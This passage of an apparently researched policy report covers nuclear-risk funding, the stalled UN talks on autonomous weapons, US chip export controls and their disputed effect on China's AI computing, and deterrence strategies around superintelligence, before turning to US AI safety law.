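Some of the lost funding has returned. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, said in 2022 that it expected to give about $10 million a year to nuclear security. In April 2025 Carnegie announced a consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge and another funder, PAX sapiens, to pay for research on reducing nuclear risks, including those that involve AI and space. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* reported that the consortium would distribute the $10.2 million over two years, probably in grants of at least $500,000, which would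 fund at most twenty projects. This comes to about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give. Some of it may not be new money, since Carnegie and Longview were already funding the field. Carl Robichaud, who directs Longview's nuclear programme, told Axios that people might look back on this as the time the field revived.

New START expired ten months later, on 5 February 2026. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and let them inspect each other's bases, although Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Experts had known the expiry date for five years, and Toma warned in 2022 that the treaty could not be extended again and that there was no prospect of a replacement. By 2025 Trump was unlikely to negotiate a successor without China, and China had broken off talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. Experts had many proposals,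 but none of the three governments was seeking them out as Nunn had.

In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. If it leads to negotiations, all three governments will need people who know how to count and inspect warheads. MacArthur's 2024 evaluation found that the same people had led the American field for decades and that newcomers had struggled to establish themselves.

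## Autonomous weapons: a global campaign and the consensus rule

Unlike MacArthur's grantees, who mostly advised officials in private, the campaigners against autonomous weapons have worked in public since 2012. They started before any army depended on the weapons they want to ban. Most of the world's governments now say they want new rules, but in November 2026 a conference of 128 states in Geneva failed to open treaty negotiations because its rules let any one state block a decision.

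### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks its own targets. A person switches it on and may set the area and the kind of target, but nobody approves the individual strike. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the government experts discussing the subject at the United Nations, describes a weapon that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A drone whose pilot watches the video and decides when to fire is not an autonomous weapon.

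The definition does not depend on AI. A landmine is arguably a crude autonomous weapon, since the victim sets it off and nobody decides who that will be. Many warships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and few people object to them. The hard cases are drones that a pilot steers towards a target but that finish the attack alone if jamming cuts the radio link. Whether such a drone "selected" its target may depend on whether its software could have switched to a different vehicle on the way.

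### From a coalition to the United Nations

Human Rights Watch and several other groups formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012 and launched it in London the following April. Some of its leaders had worked on the landmine ban, including Jody Williams, who shared a Nobel Peace Prize for it. In 2018 the coalition had 75 member organisations in 32 countries, according to Mercado Militar's *Potencias bloquean conversaciones formales sobre los "robots asesinos"*. By 2026 it had more than 300 member organisations.

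In July 2015, several thousand AI and robotics researchers joined the campaign by signing an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from AI. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk also signed it. The letter argued that autonomous weapons would need no rare materials, would soon be cheap, and would end up with terrorists and dictators. Matthew Meselson had made much the same argument against germ weapons. In 2017, Musk and 115 other founders of robotics and AI companies sent the United Nations a second letter.

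The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, probably has more influence with military lawyers than any campaign group. In 2021 it proposed banning autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or that target people, and restricting the rest. In 2023 its president and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a treaty by 2026. They renewed the call in August 2026, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

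Less is publicly known about who pays for the campaign. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* describes one participant, Lex International, as a philanthropic fund. Its founder, Beatrice Fihn, previously ran the campaign for the nuclear ban treaty. Without a figure for total spending, nobody can estimate the campaign's cost-effectiveness.

### How one state can stop a text

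The campaigners took their case to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol, either when they decide whether to negotiate or when they adopt the text. They must also agree on an agenda at every meeting in between. If each of the 128 members independently had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, the proposal would pass about 28 per cent of the time.

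A state can use procedure to avoid arguing about the weapon. The members' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report.

The rule also weakens the majority's bargaining position. Supporters of a treaty tend to give way because they would lose years of work if the talks collapsed, while a government that wants no treaty would lose nothing.

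The consensus rule does not always prevent a ban. In 1995 the members outlawed lasers designed to blind people, before any army had fielded them in large numbers. The Pentagon had dropped its opposition that year. Few officers had built careers around these lasers, as was also true of germ weapons in 1969.

The convention's members have moved much more slowly on autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and that members then set up a formal group. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty, and 26 countries supported a complete ban. The campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, named Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia as the main opponents. At the 2021 review conference, members could agree only to keep talking. Fortune (2021) reported that the American delegate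 called this "a dream mandate" because it ruled nothing out.

### The conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations, which they wanted to finish within a year, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

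Support had grown quickly. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states, 66 of them members of the convention, that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. During the conference, the campaign counted more than 95 in favour of a treaty. *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a news agency report carried by Business Standard, put the number at around 100.

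On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reported that no other state backed the demand, but one objection was enough to block the agenda. Members continued in informal meetings without observers such as the European Union. The United States then proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026).

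Diplomats described the other positions to Politico and the Guardian. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) and Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* relay the two outlets' reports.

| Government | Position |
|---|---|
| The seven proposers | A binding treaty within a year; some softened their demands in the final hours |
| Russia | Against binding rules; obstructed the formal meetings all week |
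| United States | Against binding rules, but looked for wording that everyone could accept |
| Israel | Against binding rules |
| Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey | Resisted binding rules |
| France | A "hybrid document" with binding and voluntary parts |
| Germany | An "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol |
| China, Iran, Ukraine | Supported a new protocol or said they were willing to |

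France and Germany were among 44 states behind a 2025 joint paper on moving to negotiations (United Nations, 2025). Both have large arms industries, and their caution a year later suggests that the campaign's count includes governments willing to negotiate but not to be bound. China may also have risked little by stating its willingness, since it could expect Russia and the United States to object.

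At about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, negotiators announced a compromise. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 working out an instrument by consensus, and then recommend its legal form. Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* reported that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said the instrument could be binding, voluntary or a mixture of the two.

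In 2021 members told the experts to elaborate "possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), and in 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument". They now want the instrument itself, which goes a little further, but at this pace a binding treaty is still several conferences away.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the deal a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. Anews reported that the Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". A diplomat from a country that favours new law told the news agency that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". That seems about right, since opponents had little to fear if the talks had collapsed.

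The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so opponents cannot veto a resolution there. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, with the backing of 163 states according to the Red Cross. But the first resolution on the subject had won 164 votes in 2023, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), and later ones won 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. The campaign had already won over nearly every government it could, and further votes of this kind are unlikely to put much more pressure on Moscow or Washington.

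### Treaties made elsewhere

Campaigners can also leave the convention and write a treaty with willing governments, as they have done for landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons.

In 1996 the convention's members restricted landmines but would not ban them. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, and 122 did so in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not join. Even so, the United States has used only one such munition since 1991, in Afghanistan in 2002, and it made none for decades after 1997. The treaty was not the only cause, because Congress had halted exports in 1992, but it made the mines embarrassing for an army that fought beside allies who had banned them. The legal trade in these mines almost disappeared. Russia was less affected, and has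 laid mines across Ukraine on a huge scale since 2022.

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many don't explode until somebody picks them up. In 2006 Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Sweden and the Holy See proposed negotiating a treaty on them under the convention, in a text reproduced in Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument*. When the proposal failed, Norway started separate talks in February 2007, and governments adopted a ban in Dublin 15 months later. The last American manufacturer stopped making the weapons in 2016. However, the Pentagon abandoned its plan to phase out the least reliable types, and in 2023 President Biden sent cluster shells to Ukraine. Neither Ukraine nor Russia, which was already using cluster munitions there, had signed the ban.

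Either side can use the consensus rule. In 2011 the United States and other producers tried to add a weaker protocol on cluster munitions to the convention. A United Nations record of the debate shows that Germany was ready to seek a compromise. Around 50 states refused, however, because they thought the protocol would undercut the treaty they had just made.

The nuclear ban treaty has had the least effect. In July 2017, 122 states voted for it at the United Nations. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the talks, and none has joined the treaty since. The treaty led some banks and pension funds to stop investing in companies that make nuclear weapons, but there is little evidence that any government gave up warheads because of it.

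Even members may leave a ban when they feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania formally left the landmine treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia, which never joined, and their governments said they might need mines to slow an invasion. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations on landmines, although the treaty has no provision for doing so.

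These treaties worked best on weapons that powerful armies could do without, and on governments and companies that cared about their reputation. In 2021 diplomats warned that a ban on autonomous weapons would be of little use if only countries that made none signed it, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). That is probably right about Russia, but the landmine case shows that it is too pessimistic about allies, banks and suppliers. A treaty negotiated outside the consensus process would at least be quick. When the United States wanted five years of talks, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that treaties can take 15 months.

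### The case for the weapons

The war in Ukraine has given armies a practical reason to want autonomy. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can complete an attack without a link is much harder to stop. Autonomy also reduces the need for operators. РБК-Україна reports that Ukrainian operators increasingly give tasks to a group of drones instead of flying each one by hand, although manufacturers expect a person to keep deciding when to strike. Supporters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* say that machines react faster than people, may make fewer mistakes and keep soldiers out of danger.

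This creates an ordinary security dilemma with an unusually bad verification problem. If only one side's drones could work despite jamming, the other side would lose soldiers within days. An inspector might find that a drone needed human approval for every strike, but its owner could remove that requirement overnight with a software update. Campaigners have no full answer to this. A ban on weapons that target people would be easier to defend than a ban on all autonomy, because battlefield evidence might reveal some breaches. Investigators would still struggle to prove who or what had chosen the target.

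Opponents of a treaty also say that existing law is enough. Commanders must already distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that in 2021 the American delegation argued that a voluntary text would help clarify what the law requires. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, agrees that the commander remains responsible but replies that "you cannot hold a machine accountable". Her colleagues add that a commander who does not know what a weapon will hit, or when, cannot make the judgements that the law demands. This is persuasive for a weapon that searches a large area for hours, but less so for a drone with ten minutes of battery left above a trench.

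The opponents have also resisted writing down how much human control existing law requires. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that Israel, Russia and the United States objected to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which the United States said was a new term and not a legal requirement. РБК-Україна reports that in September 2026 American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the experts' draft and removed a provision that a person should check targets identified by AI before a strike. They evidently do not think existing law requires such a check, which gives those who want one a good reason to seek new law.

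Some people within states are also starting to benefit from the weapons. In September 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command and cited Ukraine's experience. A four-star general will lead it, and the Pentagon intends to set it up by 1 October 2027, according to Report's *US keen to establish Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027* (2026). Hegseth also commissioned a study of future warfare from three outsiders, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. They include Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, and Musk, who had signed both of the researchers' letters. By the time the UN experts report in 2028, American officers will be building careers in a command that depends on these weapons, as Air Force officers once built careers on missiles.

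### Whether the campaign has slowed anyone

So far the campaign does not appear to have slowed any major military power. The American policy that looks most like a result of the campaign is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials must have drafted it for their own reasons, because the Pentagon issued it in November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published its first report on the subject and months before the campaign's public launch. The directive also permits autonomous weapons that pass a review. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone video for the Pentagon, and the company let the contract lapse, but other firms took over the work.

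Observers disagree about whether armies have started using autonomous weapons. Experts told the news agency DPA in November 2026 that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, but ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* calls them "already a reality". The disagreement is partly about definitions, since some people count a drone that completes an attack after losing contact with its pilot and others do not. If armies have held back, unreliable software and commanders' dislike of losing control explain it at least as well as the campaign does.

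The campaign has had a clearer influence on diplomacy. Members of the convention agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in November 2013, 13 months after the coalition formed, and would probably have started several years later without the coalition. The campaign has also helped to make human control a normal subject for governments, and American officials say Trump and Xi have discussed it. But no army has yet had to give up a weapon it wanted as a result.

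While Russia is fighting in Ukraine, the chance that it will accept a binding text in 2028 looks well below one in ten. A separate treaty against autonomous weapons that target people has better prospects, especially if Brazil, Austria and the other proposers start on it before 2028 instead of waiting for the experts. Such a treaty would probably affect arms manufacturers and their banks in Europe first, as the landmine treaty did. Countries that border Russia would be the hardest to recruit.

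## Chip export controls and the dispute over whether they slow or feed the AI race

Autonomous weapons are hard to limit because an army can change a drone's software overnight, but the most capable AI systems also depend on hardware that only a few companies can make. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Unlike the treaties on germ weapons and nuclear tests, the controls restrain only the rival. Some of the researchers whose work helped lead to the controls feared a catastrophe from AI, but critics think the controls have made the race worse.

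### A narrow supply chain

Training an AI model means repeating simple arithmetic on a vast scale, and the chips that do it best were developed from ones built to draw computer games. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of them and relies on TSMC in Taiwan to make the most advanced ones. These chips also need fast memory, and two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it. Memory makers have struggled to keep up with demand, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

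TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines use light of a very short wavelength to print a chip's finest features, and each costs around $200 million or more. A chipmaker without one can expose the same layer several times on an older machine, as China's SMIC does, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. A government with influence over Nvidia, TSMC and ASML can therefore limit how much AI computing power another country has.

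The rules of October 2022 required licences to sell China the fastest AI chips or the equipment to make advanced chips. They covered a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed of its A100 chip, slowed its connections to other chips by a third and sold it to China as the A800. A year later officials closed this gap and extended the limits to Chinese companies' operations abroad, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* recounts. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of its H100 but more memory. The H20 was still useful because memory often limits how fast a trained model runs.

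### How researchers reached the policy

In January 2019 Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with catastrophic risks. In April 2020 two CSET researchers, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, argued that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan should restrict sales of chipmaking machines so that China would keep depending on democracies for advanced chips. Congress had set up a National Security Commission on AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and CSET's director, Jason Matheny, was a member. The commission's final report, in March 2021, urged the same three countries to align their controls and keep China at least two generations behind in chipmaking. That year Matheny, Khan and another CSET fellow, Tarun Chhabra, took jobs in the Biden White House.

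The funding, papers, recommendations and jobs are all on the public record, but the claim that the papers caused the rules is an inference. It is plausible, since the rules targeted chipmaking machines much as Khan and Flynn had proposed, and few officials had the technical knowledge to write them. However, the first Trump administration had already begun pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to stop ASML selling its most advanced machines to China, and in 2020 it cut off Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, from TSMC. Matheny had also left for RAND three months before the rules came out. Without CSET, Biden's officials would very likely still have tightened the controls, perhaps a year or two later and with cruder rules.

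Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes the CSET grant as paying for advice to governments on matters such as technology competition between great powers. It also acknowledges that the funder often could not tell whether achieving a policy goal would do good or harm. In its example, a $1 million grant with a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, is worth 40 units on average. Adding a 20 per cent chance of 100 units of harm halves the value to 20. If the chance of harm were also 40 per cent, the grant would be worth nothing on average, even if it often changed policy. Chip controls are a good example of this uncertainty, because people who agree about the dangers of AI disagree about whether the controls reduce them.

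### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, but took 18 months to replace it. Chinese companies could not legally buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how data centres multiplied in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.

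President Trump repeatedly changed his policy on individual chips. He halted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic, if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. Over the next six months chip companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). Approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

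A scandal then hardened opinion in Washington. In late October 2026 The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who says he does not believe she was a spy. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board.

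On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the rental of computing power. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Lawyers at WilmerHale see this as a sign of a split within the government.

The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it about 15,800 units. The limit is therefore equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, while leading models need tens of thousands. The rule also requires licences for most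 advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion.

The rule may be open to legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that export law did not cover renting computing power, and had urged Congress to pass a bill on the subject, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bureau now says that such rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023.

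| Measure | What it does | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Required licences for advanced chips worldwide | Never enforced; formally withdrawn in November |
| H200 sales to China | Case-by-case licences, with a payment to the US government | Still possible with a licence; Nvidia says it has stopped selling them |
| Remote access rule | Limits computing power rented to Chinese companies abroad | In force since 19 November |
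| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Cleared for the annual defence bill; awaiting a final vote |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips | Cleared for the same bill |
| Match Act | Tightens limits on chipmaking tools, after talks with allies | Cleared for the same bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Gives BIS clear authority over rented computing | Passed by the House only |
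| Gain AI Act | Would have given American buyers first call on AI chips | Dropped from the 2025 defence bill |

The bills were ready when the scandal broke. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had backed the AI Overwatch Act by 42 to 2 in January. If the chip measures are included in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, Trump would have to veto the whole bill to stop them. The last senator whose approval the three bills needed gave it on 3 December, shortly before he opened a televised hearing with Huang, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

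### Who profits from selling

During the missile gap, the company that made the Atlas missile stood to gain from alarm about the Soviet Union, whereas Nvidia loses money when Washington is alarmed about China. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips to China, while officials and legislators concerned with security favour competition. Nvidia's interests still don't favour restraint, since it profits most when both countries build as fast as they can.

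Huang and his supporters argue that strict controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Nvidia's defenders say the company cannot track every chip it sells. For years Huang said there was no evidence of smuggling, and once pointed out that one of Nvidia's systems weighed nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. At the December hearing Huang conceded that smugglers had got Nvidia chips into China but denied that the company had knowingly helped, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

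Nvidia has also changed its position on tracking. An industry group it belongs to had called location tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its tracking software, which already monitored more than 100,000 processors (Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026)). This gives legislators who want a tracking requirement strong evidence that it is feasible.

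Nvidia's lobbying worked well until the scandal. In 2025 the company, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop the Gain AI Act. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the bill, told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it. Huang said that he had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom and attended a $1 million dinner at Mar-a-Lago. Few researchers could hope for similar access to the president, though these payments do not prove that Huang bought any decision.

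Some AI firms support export controls. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compared selling H200s to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Microsoft and Amazon backed the Gain AI Act, which would have given them priority over Chinese customers for scarce chips. These firms have commercial reasons to support controls, as Nvidia does to oppose them. Supporters in Congress include Banks, a conservative Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. At the hearing, Warren accused Huang of boosting his company's profits "by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

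### Time for caution, or a reason to hurry

Supporters of controls who worry about AI itself want a longer lead so that the leader has time to be careful. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and needs nine months to test a dangerous new system properly. If it runs the tests, China overtakes it. If controls lengthen the lead to 12 months, the United States can finish the tests and still be three months ahead. China might also give up if the lead were longer, as in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model.

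Controls could also help enforce an agreement. Governments can count chips much more easily than inspect software, especially while so few factories make them. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit the largest training runs, inspectors could use records of who held which chips to decide where to look. The United States could offer China more chips in return for inspections, and cut off the supply if China cheated.

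Even if export controls lengthen America's lead over China, nobody has to use the extra time for caution. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also race each other, so a company with a year's lead over China may be only weeks ahead of its nearest American rival. Unless the government makes them all slow down together, they will probably use the time to build more capable systems. So far the American government has mostly traded its leverage for things other than a slowdown. The public terms of the H200 deal gave it a share of the proceeds but included no request that China slow its AI programme.

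Critics also think the controls feed a security dilemma. In September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms. China replied in October with sweeping controls on rare earths, metals Western factories need for magnets and electronics. Both governments suspended their measures after Trump met Xi. Controls may even give China less reason to avoid a war over Taiwan, because a country that cannot buy TSMC's best chips loses less if fighting destroys the factories. But rivalry over chips has not ended diplomacy, since Trump still met Xi the week Washington issued the remote access rule, which came out the day he left for Asia.

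Embargoes can also create competitors. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) cites the American decision in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions. European manufacturers began to sell satellites without American parts, American companies lost business, and Congress eventually loosened the rules. Tiahrt also points to Huawei's rising chip shipments. If China came to make all its own chips, the United States could no longer threaten to cut off supply and would lose much of its ability to count China's chips.

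China was already pursuing self-sufficiency before the export controls, with its "Made in China 2025" plan dating from 2015. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. It therefore seems unlikely that Nvidia could have kept China dependent for long by selling freely. The controls have given Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei, but they have also denied Huawei and its suppliers the machines they need to catch up.

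### Effects on Chinese computing power

Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that China's leading AI laboratories still use Nvidia chips for their flagship models, and that China is at least ten years behind in making the best chips. An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggests that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories carry traces of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can only rent or smuggle. These models may therefore have depended on gaps in the export controls, which weakens the popular argument that good Chinese models show the controls do not matter.

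ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips supply about a fifth of China's AI computing, and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates a similar overall share, 23 per cent. It expects China to have the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026 and to add 1.3 million in 2027, about half of them through rental, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026). ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule now that Huang is back.

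By the institute's estimate, a rule that ended all existing and planned rentals would leave China with the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2027 instead of 3 million. That assumes perfect enforcement and no replacements. Smuggling alone could undo much of that reduction. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be about a million chips. That number is hard to reconcile with the institute's total, which suggests that nobody has a very good count.

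The remote access rule is already disrupting some companies' plans. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, cancelled a $150 million lease of Blackwell chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Samsung and TSMC held back some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences. Several Chinese laboratories are reportedly lengthening the time between new models from six months to a year or more. But a few weeks of disruption is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, since companies may find other suppliers.

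Some evidence also supports critics of the controls. Huawei has announced that its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule, although the chips it plans for that year will trail Nvidia's best. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. If V5 performs well, it will show that a Chinese company can train a leading model mainly on domestic hardware.

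The controls seem to reduce China's computing power now while encouraging a domestic chip industry that could later replace the lost chips. Which effect matters more depends on when AI becomes dangerous enough to justify a pause. If that happens in 2027 or 2028, a chip shortage at that time could matter a great deal. If it takes until the late 2030s, Huawei may have caught up, and the United States will have used its leverage early.

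### Three strategies

Many officials and some AI companies want the United States to keep as large a lead in AI as possible. Amodei has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", in a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote. Strict export controls follow naturally from this position. Its weakness is that a Chinese government that took the goal seriously would have strong reasons to smuggle chips, spy or sabotage.

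*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that any state making a bid for dominance through superintelligence would face sabotage by its rivals, from cyberattacks on training runs to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They propose to build a system of deterrence on this threat, so that no state would dare to make the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already exists.

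To keep deterrence stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see enough of them to avoid panic. Chip controls have a narrower purpose in this plan than in the first strategy. They compare chips to uranium and want reliable tracking of the best ones, mainly to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states.

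Katzke and Futerman agree that a rival might attack a superintelligence project, but they see this as a reason not to start one. They describe three ways a state could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, but that contradicts the case for racing. It might keep the project secret, but that is unlikely for a project of that size. Or its rivals might believe they could still win, but then victory is far from assured. Katzke and Futerman therefore disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about whether sabotage can stay limited. A cyberattack that spoils a training run might deter the next attempt, but a missile strike on American soil could start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent. A government that cannot tell how close its rival is may also strike too early. Nuclear deterrence relies on a much clearer signal, because the destruction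 of a city is obvious.

*The Manhattan Trap* also has a weak point in its argument that verification would work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. By late 2026, the companies closest to such a system were commercial ones that trained their models on the same kinds of chips used to serve ordinary customers. Inspectors would have to judge what a data centre was computing, which is much harder than finding the data centre.

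Katzke and Futerman distinguish a general lead in technology from a race to superintelligence, and their strategy does not require the United States to give up that lead. Chip controls could fit the strategy if they led to an agreement that bound both the United States and China. The Chip Security Act would be only a partial step towards such an agreement because it covers only exported chips. It would give the US government more information about where those chips went, without giving the Chinese government any information about data centres in the United States.

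## AI safety law in the United States, 2023 to 2026

Unlike export controls, which restrain a rival country, safety laws restrain a country's own companies, which can object that the rival will not have to obey them. Between 2023 and 2026, American AI firms and investors raised this objection to bills requiring developers to test their systems, publish safety plans or report accidents. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted such laws, but Congress had not.

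### From licences to the race with China

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate committee that the government license the most capable AI models. Two years later he told senators that requiring official approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says companies called themselves "pro-regulation" throughout 2023. It argues that talk of human-level AI has since become "the argument to end all other arguments".

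According to the China argument, a safety rule slows American developers and raises their expenses but doesn't affect Chinese developers, so the American lead shrinks. If AI will decide which country is stronger, the argument goes, losing the lead does more harm than the accidents the rule would have prevented.

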